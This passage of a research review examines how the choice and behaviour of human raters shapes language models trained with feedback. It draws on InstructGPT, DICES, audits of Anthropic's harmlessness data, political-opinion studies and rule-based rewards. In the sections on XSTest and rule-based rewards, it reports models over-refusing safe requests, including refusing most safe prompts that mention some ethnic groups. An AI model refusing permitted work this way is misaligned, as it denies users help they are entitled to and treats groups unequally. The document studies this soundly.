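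Raters can also disagree because they read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Both may answer consistently for months, so asking them again won't reveal the problem. In DICES, ordinary raters and experts cited company policy at similar rates but often for different conversations, which suggests that they understood the policy differently. Close contact with a small team, as at OpenAI, can correct a misreading or spread it to everyone. Splitting a vague question can help. Pluralis, for example, has separate questions for whether an answer is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate, so raters can mark the clock as safe but inappropriate instead of forcing both judgements into one label.

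Raters may understand the question, hold firm opinions and still disagree because they have different values. Neither clearer instructions nor repeated questions will remove this kind of disagreement, and a developer who treats it as error will favour one side. The result then depends on who is in the pool. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that DICES can't fully separate sincere differences from mistakes, so nobody knows how much of the gap over the lynching reply comes from values rather than knowledge or attention.

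## Training experiments that change who does the rating

Disagreement among raters affects a model only if training passes it on, and a few experiments have tested whether it does.

### OpenAI's tests with new raters

The best evidence that the choice of raters may matter little comes from two tests of InstructGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In one, OpenAI's researchers hired people who had supplied no training data to judge answers from InstructGPT and from GPT-3, the model they had started from. These new raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did.

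For the other test, the researchers divided their original raters into five groups. They trained a reward model on the ratings of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They ran the procedure from three random starting points to reduce the effect of chance. On average, the reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of raters left out.

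The 2.8-point drop in accuracy is small. Any two of the original raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a new rater's choices almost as well as another rater would have. If it had mainly learned individual raters' quirks, its accuracy should have fallen much further.

Still, neither test can show that a very different pool would have produced the same model. All the raters in the five-way split had passed the same screening test. If the groups were equal, each reward model learned from about 32 of the 40 raters and was tested on the rest. A bias that all 40 shared would not lower its accuracy. The held-out raters hadn't taken the screening test, but they came from the same vendors. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters did, though the two groups may not have judged the same comparisons.

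The choice was also easy. The original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and GPT-3 often failed to do the task. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote a list of other story ideas. Raters with opposite views about harm would agree that this is a poor answer.

Most of the requests were ordinary too. About 46% were for generated text and another 11% were for ideas. The researchers' sample prompts include a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. Few people would disagree about whether that request is harmful, and an average over thousands of similar prompts can hide serious disagreement about the rest.

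Suppose that 2% of comparisons involve a dispute about harm, and that a reward model correctly predicts held-out raters' choices 30% of the time on those and 72.4% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 71.6%, a drop smaller than the 0.9-point margin of error on OpenAI's figure for held-out groups. If instead 5% of the comparisons accounted for the whole measured drop of 2.8 points, accuracy on those would have fallen by 56 points to about 16%, far below chance.

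OpenAI's researchers call their work with held-out raters preliminary. They write that broader groups of users, and requests that people disagree about, need more study.

### An older warning about individual habits

Three years earlier, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) had found a much larger effect. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* examined three datasets that developers used to train and test language understanding. Hired workers had written the questions or sentences in these datasets rather than rating them. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

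The researchers trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on each dataset. Its accuracy rose when they gave it the writer's identity along with each question. In a separate experiment, they tested the model on questions from sets of five writers whose work it had never seen, and compared the results with those from a random test set of the same size.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
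|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on five unseen writers (points) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The drop in OpenBookQA occurred with all five sets of writers, though each set had only about 40 to 130 questions. The smaller gain from identities in CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

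Writers missing from the training data might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training data, keeping its total size the same. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had therefore needed examples of that person's writing, not easier questions. In MNLI, the same step made little difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was more robust because it was larger and its work was divided more evenly. That fits with OpenBookQA, where one person had written 24% of the examples.

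This result belongs to an earlier period, and it probably overstates the danger for ratings, because someone who writes a whole question leaves many more traces than someone who picks one of two answers. OpenAI ran the same kind of test on reward models with its five-way split and found a drop of under three points. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), which cites the 2019 work, proposes using the differences between annotators to build better models, by representing individual annotators in them. The original warning applies most directly to pools like Anthropic's in 2022, where the same few people wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

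Geva and colleagues recommended that the people who create a test set be different from those who created the training data. OpenAI followed this principle by using held-out raters, but testing with new raters from a similar group doesn't show how a model would do with raters from a different one.

### Models trained on different social groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Their paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, was presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The researchers recruited 1,095 people online, almost all in the United States or Germany. Each person rated only five answers, so nobody could dominate the data.

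About three people rated each of 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety training. To get a range of opinions, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a supporter of equality. The instructions defined toxicity as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on groups, so the study covers offensive language better than it covers politely worded harms, such as advice to take a wrong dose.

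Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. The paper's abstract reports the difference in odds, which is 18%. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. Politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on toxicity ratings, but they did affect ratings of emotional awareness, meaning how well an answer recognised the user's feelings. The odds of a more favourable rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones.

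Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, so the raters' gender made about a seventh as much difference as training did. Models trained on liberals' ratings produced about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between White and Black participants' models was about the same. The groups' influence was also narrow. For example, women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness,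 and White and liberal participants' emotional-awareness ratings did not significantly change toxicity.

These results show that changing the raters can change a model even when everyone works from the same definitions and the same collection of answers. They don't show which group's model is better. Black participants found more emotional awareness in the original answers than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower for it. More generous scoring alone is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers describe each training pair as a higher-rated answer and a lower-rated one, and adding a point to every score would produce the same pairs. The groups may have valued different answers, and GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to that of White and liberal participants. Black participants might have preferred the models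 trained on their ratings, but Ali and colleagues did not ask them to judge the results.

The researchers checked the AI grader against two human experts on 50 answers, and agreement averaged 85%. That is reasonable for a rough measure, but a five-point gap could appear if the grader's mistakes happened to favour one group's style.

The results may also reflect chance in who was recruited. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the matching set of White participants' ratings could be no larger. Training seven models shows that the effect doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities, but all seven learned from the same people, so their agreement is weak evidence of what another 138 Black participants would have taught them. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44, where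 1 would be perfect.

The models were weak by current standards. On a general-knowledge test with four options per question, two of the seven scored between 23% and 25% before fine-tuning, about what guessing would achieve. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that conservatives, older adults and gender minorities were underrepresented, and that both countries are Western and rich.

### Technical choices that mattered more

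The same study varied how the researchers processed the ratings. These decisions changed toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

| Change | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | −0.084 |
| Direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO | −0.139 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for scoring above the average of several answers to the same prompt. For that comparison, the researchers trained the models on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

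Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping every rating works better because disagreement is useful information. Their own results leave room for a simpler explanation. They compared five ways of handling several ratings of one answer:

| Method | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
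| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many labels as a majority vote. Keeping only answers with unanimous scores leaves very few labels, because participants' scores differed on about 85% of answers. Some of the gap must therefore come from differences in the amount of data.

Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping all of them, even though it leaves one label per answer and hides the disagreement, as a majority vote does. The majority vote may have done worse because three people using a five-point scale often have no majority. If they rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, the researchers break the tie at random and may record a 5, whereas the average is 2.67, which rounds to 3. This would also explain why the majority vote did little better than one rating picked at random. The experiment is therefore good evidence against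 majority votes with few raters and many options, but weaker evidence that a model benefits from training on the disagreement itself.

The scale comparison has a similar weakness. Participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their scores afterwards. The yes-or-no version left out every neutral rating, so it too had less data.

### Country-specific and personalised training

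*CARE* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They compared it with the original model and with a version trained on general preference data. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed after the cultural training. This suggests that the training did little harm to the model's general abilities, but also that a developer who looks only at general benchmarks could miss the effect of a new rater pool. The cultural and general datasets differed in their questions as well as their sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

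Training for a country may not bring a model closer to the people who live there. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measures how well models represent surveyed populations. On a question about happiness, fine-tuning for Germany improved the match in 37.5% of comparisons within Germany (18 of 48) and 38.0% of comparisons in the other countries. On average, the match became slightly worse both in Germany and elsewhere. Happiness is a different subject from harm, and cultural fine-tuning need not use ratings, but researchers who hire German raters still have to check whether Germans find the resulting model any better.

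Even a clear preference for the new model can mislead. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning, people consistently preferred models trained on preferences to those that weren't. The trained models also wrote longer answers, by 71 characters in the first reply and 297 over a whole conversation, and length predicted preference. After the researchers controlled for length, an answer's specificity predicted ratings better than the other traits they measured. If one rater pool happens to teach a model to write more, new raters may prefer it for reasons unrelated to harm.

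### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would start with one base model, one set of prompts and answers, and one set of rating instructions. The researchers would then collect the same number of ratings, say 5,000, from each of several pools:

| Pool | People | Source | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | One data company | Equal |
| Large | 400 | The same company | Equal |
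| Concentrated | 400 | The same company | Five people do 80% |
| Broad | 400 | Users and people affected by the model | Equal |
| Specialist | 40 | Pharmacists, housing lawyers and similar professions | Equal |

Comparing the large pool with the small and concentrated pools would measure the effects of size and concentration, respectively. Comparing it with the broad pool would reveal bias in the company's recruitment. The specialists' ratings would show how much the results depend on knowledge that ordinary raters lack, though the specialists would also differ from the other raters in income and education.

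One small pool and one broad pool aren't enough, because a researcher could mistake a chance difference between them for an effect of recruitment. In the earlier example, where people's personal leanings have a standard deviation of 1, two random pools of 40 from the same company would typically differ by about 0.22 in their average score. Three separate pools of each kind, with several training runs per pool, would give some idea of how much results vary by chance.

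Most of the prompts should be disputed cases, such as the landlord's polite letter, the calm answer with the wrong dose and the cheerful reply about the lynching tree. A separate panel of about 100 people per item could identify these cases beforehand. The researchers should include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, to measure over-refusal, and some ordinary requests for comparison with InstructGPT. The instructions should cover some of the harms and leave out others, because pools may differ most where raters have to use their own judgment. Training with two or more drift penalties would also help show how far each one amplifies the differences between pools.

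Held-out raters from every group would then compare the models' answers without knowing which pool had trained which model. The researchers would match the answers for length or adjust the results for differences in length. Specialists who had not supplied training data would check facts such as doses, because a popular answer can be wrong. If raters prefer one model 55% of the time, the researchers would need about 780 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They would need that many for each group and each type of dispute they wanted to examine separately, and a few raters making many judgements each could not supply enough independent ones.

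This would be expensive for a university team but not for a large developer. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 in total, or about $1.10 for each answer rated. At that rate, 15 pools of 5,000 ratings would cost about $82,000, not counting the higher fees for specialists and the cost of training and testing.

Each possible result would suggest a different remedy. If each group preferred the model trained on its own members' ratings, the developer would face a conflict of values that hiring more people from the same company wouldn't resolve. If every group preferred the specialists' model on questions about medicines, ordinary raters probably lacked the relevant knowledge, and a few pharmacists might help more than hundreds of extra raters. If held-out raters could find no difference even on the disputed cases, OpenAI's choice of a small, closely supervised team would look much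 safer than it does on current evidence.

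## What audits of datasets and released models show

Experiments that change the raters are rare, so most evidence of bias comes from audits. Researchers look for a bias in a dataset or finished model, then try to trace it to its source, which is usually harder than finding it.

### What Anthropic's harmlessness data contains

In 2022, Anthropic published the comparisons its workers had made, and developers have since used them to train more than 200 models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited this dataset. About 73% of it concerns helpfulness, and the other 27%, which concerns harm, comes from workers' attempts to provoke the model.

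The auditors drew 4,200 of the 42,000 or so preferred replies in the harm part at random and sorted them by hand:

| Category | What the preferred reply did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produced nonsense, repeated the request or asked for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Did what the worker asked, or insulted a minority group | 43.7% |

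Only one auditor read each conversation, so some borderline cases are probably in the wrong row. These mistakes would have to be very common to turn 12% into a majority.

These figures are a poor basis for blaming the workers. Someone given two harmful replies can only pick the milder one, and will sensibly pick a row of punctuation marks over a slur. The dataset then lists that choice as the preferred answer. A larger or more varied pool of workers would have faced the same pairs, because the weak model of the time wrote them.

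The workers chose the subjects themselves. Their provocations ranged from violent crime to "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" The dataset doesn't label their severity, so comparisons about soup and murder have equal weight in training.

### Refusals that depend on the group mentioned

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on three versions of the dataset. They chose older models without extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from this data. One version contained only the helpfulness part, another contained everything, and the third left out every conversation whose prompt mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

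They measured refusals with XSTest, an early test of over-refusal that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It combines unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Prompts refused, by training data | GPT-2 Large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
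|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts: helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Safe prompts: whole dataset | 33.7% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Safe prompts: identity terms removed | 23.2% | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| Unsafe prompts: helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe prompts: whole dataset | 61.2% | 44.2% | 62.5% |
| Unsafe prompts: identity terms removed | 49.2% | 39.3% | 59.3% |

The harm data taught these models to refuse requests, including many safe ones. Some of the replies that the program counted as refusals expressed confusion rather than caution, such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". These resemble the confused replies that workers had preferred to toxic ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's answers after training on the whole dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on only the helpfulness part.

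To compare groups, the auditors rewrote 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, once for each of the 50 identity terms. After training on the whole dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of those about young people and 20% of those about older people. The words "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness part of the training data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harm part. Removing the conversations with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group, but it also left the models with less training data.

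This comparison traces the unequal treatment to the dataset, but not to prejudice in the raters' judgments. If hundreds of workers try to provoke racist remarks about Black people and correctly prefer refusals, while few ask ordinary questions about Black people, a model can learn to refuse whenever the group comes up. Fair-minded raters could produce this result, so a developer would do better to add harmless questions about each group than to replace the raters.

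These refusal rates come from models far weaker than today's assistants, but a related problem persists in recent reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. An overall score can hide this because the two tendencies cancel out. The models that avoid stereotypes most strongly sometimes prefer an irrelevant response to a coherent one that contains a stereotype. A high rank on a standard benchmark did not predict less gender or occupational bias.

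### What a reward model learned from the same comparisons

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used Anthropic's dataset to study two reward models released by OpenAssistant's developers. One had learned only from other data, and the second had also learned from Anthropic's comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each text in the dataset had any of 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or eloquence. They then fitted this formula to the reward scores:

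reward of a text = baseline for its prompt + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't. Its β, which the researchers call the feature imprint, is how many points it adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.09 points gives an answer an 89% chance of being preferred. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The comparisons therefore moved the reward model towards what the workers had been asked to judge, at least with harmlessness as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

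The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human rejected. It was 43% in the first model and 26% in the second. The detailed results show that the 26% covers all 160,800 pairs, although the abstract can be read as limiting it to pairs where AI labels disagreed with the human choice.

Revel and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo's marks to work out which answer in each pair it favoured. The marks showed no preference in 73% of pairs, so the agreement rates below must refer to the other 27%.

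| Reward model's score, without and with Anthropic's data | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the human both times | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only with the data | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only without the data | 8% | 47% |
| Matched neither time | 18% | 34% |

"Resistance" is a strong word for the reward model's disagreement with the recorded choices. OpenAI's raters disagreed with one another about as often, and a reward model that evens out individual raters' mistakes should sometimes contradict the recorded choice. Many pairs were also nearly indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could reverse their order.

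The low agreement in the last row suggests that many of those human choices were mistakes or close calls. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may have learned the same idea of harm from similar pretraining text, so both could be wrong where the worker was right. Revel and colleagues raise the possibility of such a shared idea but could not test it without the pretraining data.

### A dialect that raters marked as toxic

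An older study gives better evidence of bias in the ratings themselves. In 2019, Sap and colleagues examined datasets used to train toxicity classifiers. Raters had marked tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

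The last step is the most useful for tracing the cause, because the tweets stayed the same and only the raters' information changed. If a developer used such a classifier as a safety filter, it would drop some harmless answers because of their dialect, with no rater there to object. Reward models may have the same problem. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) cites Mire and colleagues' finding of dialect bias in them.

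### Whose opinions the models give

Other audits compare models with opinion surveys. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the answers of the public and of 60 groups:

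match = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

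The next table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model matched all of these groups less well, but its match with liberals and the rich fell least. The match worsened partly because the model usually gave over 99% of the probability to a single option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while real liberals' answers vary far more. One would expect this if training amplified a modest majority, as in the calculation with a low drift penalty.

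OpenAI's tuned models matched the opinions of well-educated people best, and most of the InstructGPT raters who answered the company's survey had degrees. The raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public, so Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the raters passed their opinions on to the models.

There are further reasons to doubt that raters' views caused the models' political shift. Few of the raters who answered the survey were American, so they are an unlikely source for the views of American liberals. The base models, which apparently hadn't learned from any raters, also matched older Americans poorly, so the lack of older people among the surveyed raters may not explain why the tuned models did. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base models, so tuning does not always cause a political shift. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the exact cause of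 the shift in OpenAI's models was unclear, although they saw a clear selection effect in OpenAI's test for agreement with researchers.

A similar audit of reward models had a very different result. Elle used seven open reward models to score every possible answer to survey questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Overall agreement with people varied a good deal between models, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar, with an average correlation of 0.67.

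The reward models and OpenAI's chat models were different products, so the two results don't contradict each other. The method may also have affected the results. If a reward model gives several answers similar scores, those scores will resemble mixed opinions, which would bring the model closer to groups whose members disagree. This could happen even if nobody from those groups had rated anything. All seven reward models came from work published in 2023, so they may not represent current ones.

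### Comparisons that narrow down the cause

A political lean in a finished product could come from the pretraining text, example answers, ratings, rating instructions, company policy or AI-made feedback. It could also come from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Different comparisons separate different causes:

| Comparison | What it isolates | What remains mixed together |
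|---|---|---|
| The same model with and without a system prompt | The system prompt | Everything in training |
| A base model and the finished model | All training after pretraining | Example answers, ratings, instructions, policy and AI feedback |
| The model before and after training on preferences | Preference training | Raters, instructions, AI graders and the choice of prompts |
| Different base models, the same ratings | The base model | Raters, instructions and everything else in the ratings |
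| The same base model and answers, different raters | The raters | Chance differences between pools |

Many recent audits compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that base models from three open-weight families were close to politically neutral overall and that their instruction-tuned versions were further left. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied bias between countries in seven pairs of models. They described incidents such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They also swapped the countries' roles, and kept only scenarios in which the models' answers were usually consistent.

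The largest change was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model's odds of favouring China were close to even, but the finished model's were about 18 to 1. Models from all three Western developers moved against China, and models from three of the four Chinese developers moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. With only seven developers, a simple test of direction could not rule out chance. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have biases that the study's questions do not reveal.

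The paper's title attributes the result to humans, but the comparison can't show which humans were responsible. Alibaba's managers could have set a policy on China, its staff could have written example answers, or its raters could have preferred patriotic answers. An AI grader could also have applied the policy without any raters.

The base model also matters, even when the ratings are the same. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

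The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. In one pair, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed only during the first third of training. In other runs, substantially reducing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Part of what looks like the raters' values can therefore come from the base model, especially when the preference dataset is small.

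Training data also points to pretraining as a source of models' political lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to find left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the data of three open model families. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, 6.3 times as common in one model's example answers, and 4.5 times as common in its preference data. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the training data (0.88), and the correlation was already present in most base models.

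Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that the documents caused the stances. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant link between the political leanings of OLMo, an open model, and its later training data. But that test was weak because OLMo's preference data had relevant documents for only 10 of the study's 32 court cases.

The studies disagree about base models partly because they measure different things. A forced choice between two countries, a survey answer and the score for a single word may not show the same bias. Base models also often continue a question instead of answering it, which makes any opinion hard to measure.

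Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama and Qwen models through their later training and tested them on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on example answers changed the models' stances quickly and often by a large amount. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, another dataset of example answers, made it more supportive of immigration instead.

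Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If OpenAI's raters encouraged that habit, they could have influenced another developer's model that was trained on those answers. An auditor who looked only at the second developer's raters would miss this influence.

Preference training usually had little effect on models' political stances, though one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in common datasets tended to take similar stances, so they gave models little information about which stance to favour. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different stances, preference training could shift the models' positions. The small effect on politics therefore reflects the similarity of the paired answers, and gives little reassurance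 about harms on which the answers do differ.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) studied OLMo 3 and 3.1, whose developers release versions from each stage of training. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version, a bias towards harmless options hardly changed while the model learned from example answers, then jumped during direct preference optimisation. The Think version, made for reasoning, went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct data compared chat answers.

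This contrast links the bias to the content of the comparisons, since preference training alone did not produce it. But *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a broader set of biases in a smaller OLMo 3 model and found that their total share roughly doubled, to 35.8%, after the model was trained on example answers, and kept rising in later stages. An audit of one kind of bias is therefore weak evidence of when in training another began.

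Even a jump in bias during preference training could come from the instructions or an AI grader rather than the raters. Developers could make the raters' influence easier to trace by publishing an anonymous ID for the rater behind each comparison, along with the instructions that rater was given. Auditors could then retrain one copy of a model without the five busiest raters' comparisons and another without the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, and check whether the bias shrinks more in the first.

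## Trials of written rules, AI graders and public input

Tracing a bias to a few busy raters helps only if the developer has a better replacement for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced some human judgements about harm with written rules that a language model applies. Both have asked members of the public what the rules should be.

### Rules scored by an AI grader

Mu and colleagues at first trained a model on their raters' data that refused every safe request. They also tested a method called rule-based rewards, which keeps human ratings for helpfulness but drops them for safety.

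First, a moderation classifier sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should firmly refuse, and those about self-harm, which need a gentler refusal. For each type, the researchers describe the ideal answer and split the description into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology", "judges the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". An AI grader reads the request, the answer and one statement. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the answer's score on that statement. The researchers also combine these scores into probabilities for five broader classes, which range from an ideal answer to one with forbidden material. They then add everything to the reward from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

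total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × (score 1) + w₂ × (score 2) + …

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers of varying quality to each of about 6,700 requests. The written rules determine which answer in a pair is better, and fitting reduces this error:

error = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better one)

The error is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose a parent asks for the right dose of a child's fever medicine, and the helpfulness reward is 1.0 for a good answer and 0.8 for a needless refusal. The good answer leads by only 0.2, so the error is 0.8. The grader gives the statement "refuses" a probability of 95% for the refusal and 2% for the good answer. A weight of −2 on that statement lowers the refusal's total to −1.1 and the good answer's to 0.96, which brings the error to zero. Each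 type of request has only about 20 weights, and a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

The rules score every answer the language model writes to these requests during training, so a needless refusal loses points whenever it turns up. This no longer depends on whether raters happened to see enough bad refusals. Mu and colleagues compared three large models, all trained on the same helpfulness ratings:

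| Safety training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score | Free of unsafe content on real unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The F1 score is a kind of average of the first two percentages that is low if either one is low. The last column uses requests from WildChat and labels from Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier.

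Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusal, but the model trained on human ratings was safer. On the WildChat requests, the rule-trained model produced unsafe content about four times as often according to Llama Guard, and more than 20 times as often according to OpenAI's own grader. The F1 score doesn't reflect this difference because it treats a needless refusal and an unsafe answer as equally bad. Even the model without safety training has a higher F1 score than the one trained on human safety ratings. A developer worried mainly about instructions for weapons could reasonably choose the human ratings.

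The two methods can also be combined. In a test on smaller models, adding the rules to a reward model trained on human safety ratings cut over-refusal by about 16 percentage points.

However, fewer people now decide what counts as a good answer. The researchers labelled the 518 answers they used to tune the grader's instructions. Members of the team also judged the finished models in the first three columns. They didn't know which model had written which answer, but they knew the policy well. Their verdicts therefore show that the model follows the policy, but not that anyone else agrees with it. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already settled the policy.

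An AI grader could close some coverage gaps, because it may have been trained on more text about medicines than most raters have read. Other gaps would shift to the classifier that sorts the requests. If it failed to recognise the request for the landlord's polite letter as a request for help with wrongdoing, the rules for safe requests would apply, and the model would earn points for writing the letter and lose them for refusing. In this experiment, people agreed with the classifier on 85% of the requests it marked as safe.

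The method also needs an accurate grader. The largest grader agreed with the researchers' labels on about 94% of the statements, but the next largest agreed on only 75%. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* warns that the method reduces human oversight and could amplify a grader's biases, and suggests combining it with human feedback. By then, OpenAI had used the method in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4.

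### A constitution in place of harm ratings

Anthropic had already tried a looser set of rules. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model can learn to avoid harm from a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer using a principle picked at random, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. That model then writes pairs of new answers, and an AI grader picks the better one according to a principle. The grader's choices replace human comparisons about harm, but people still compare answers for helpfulness.

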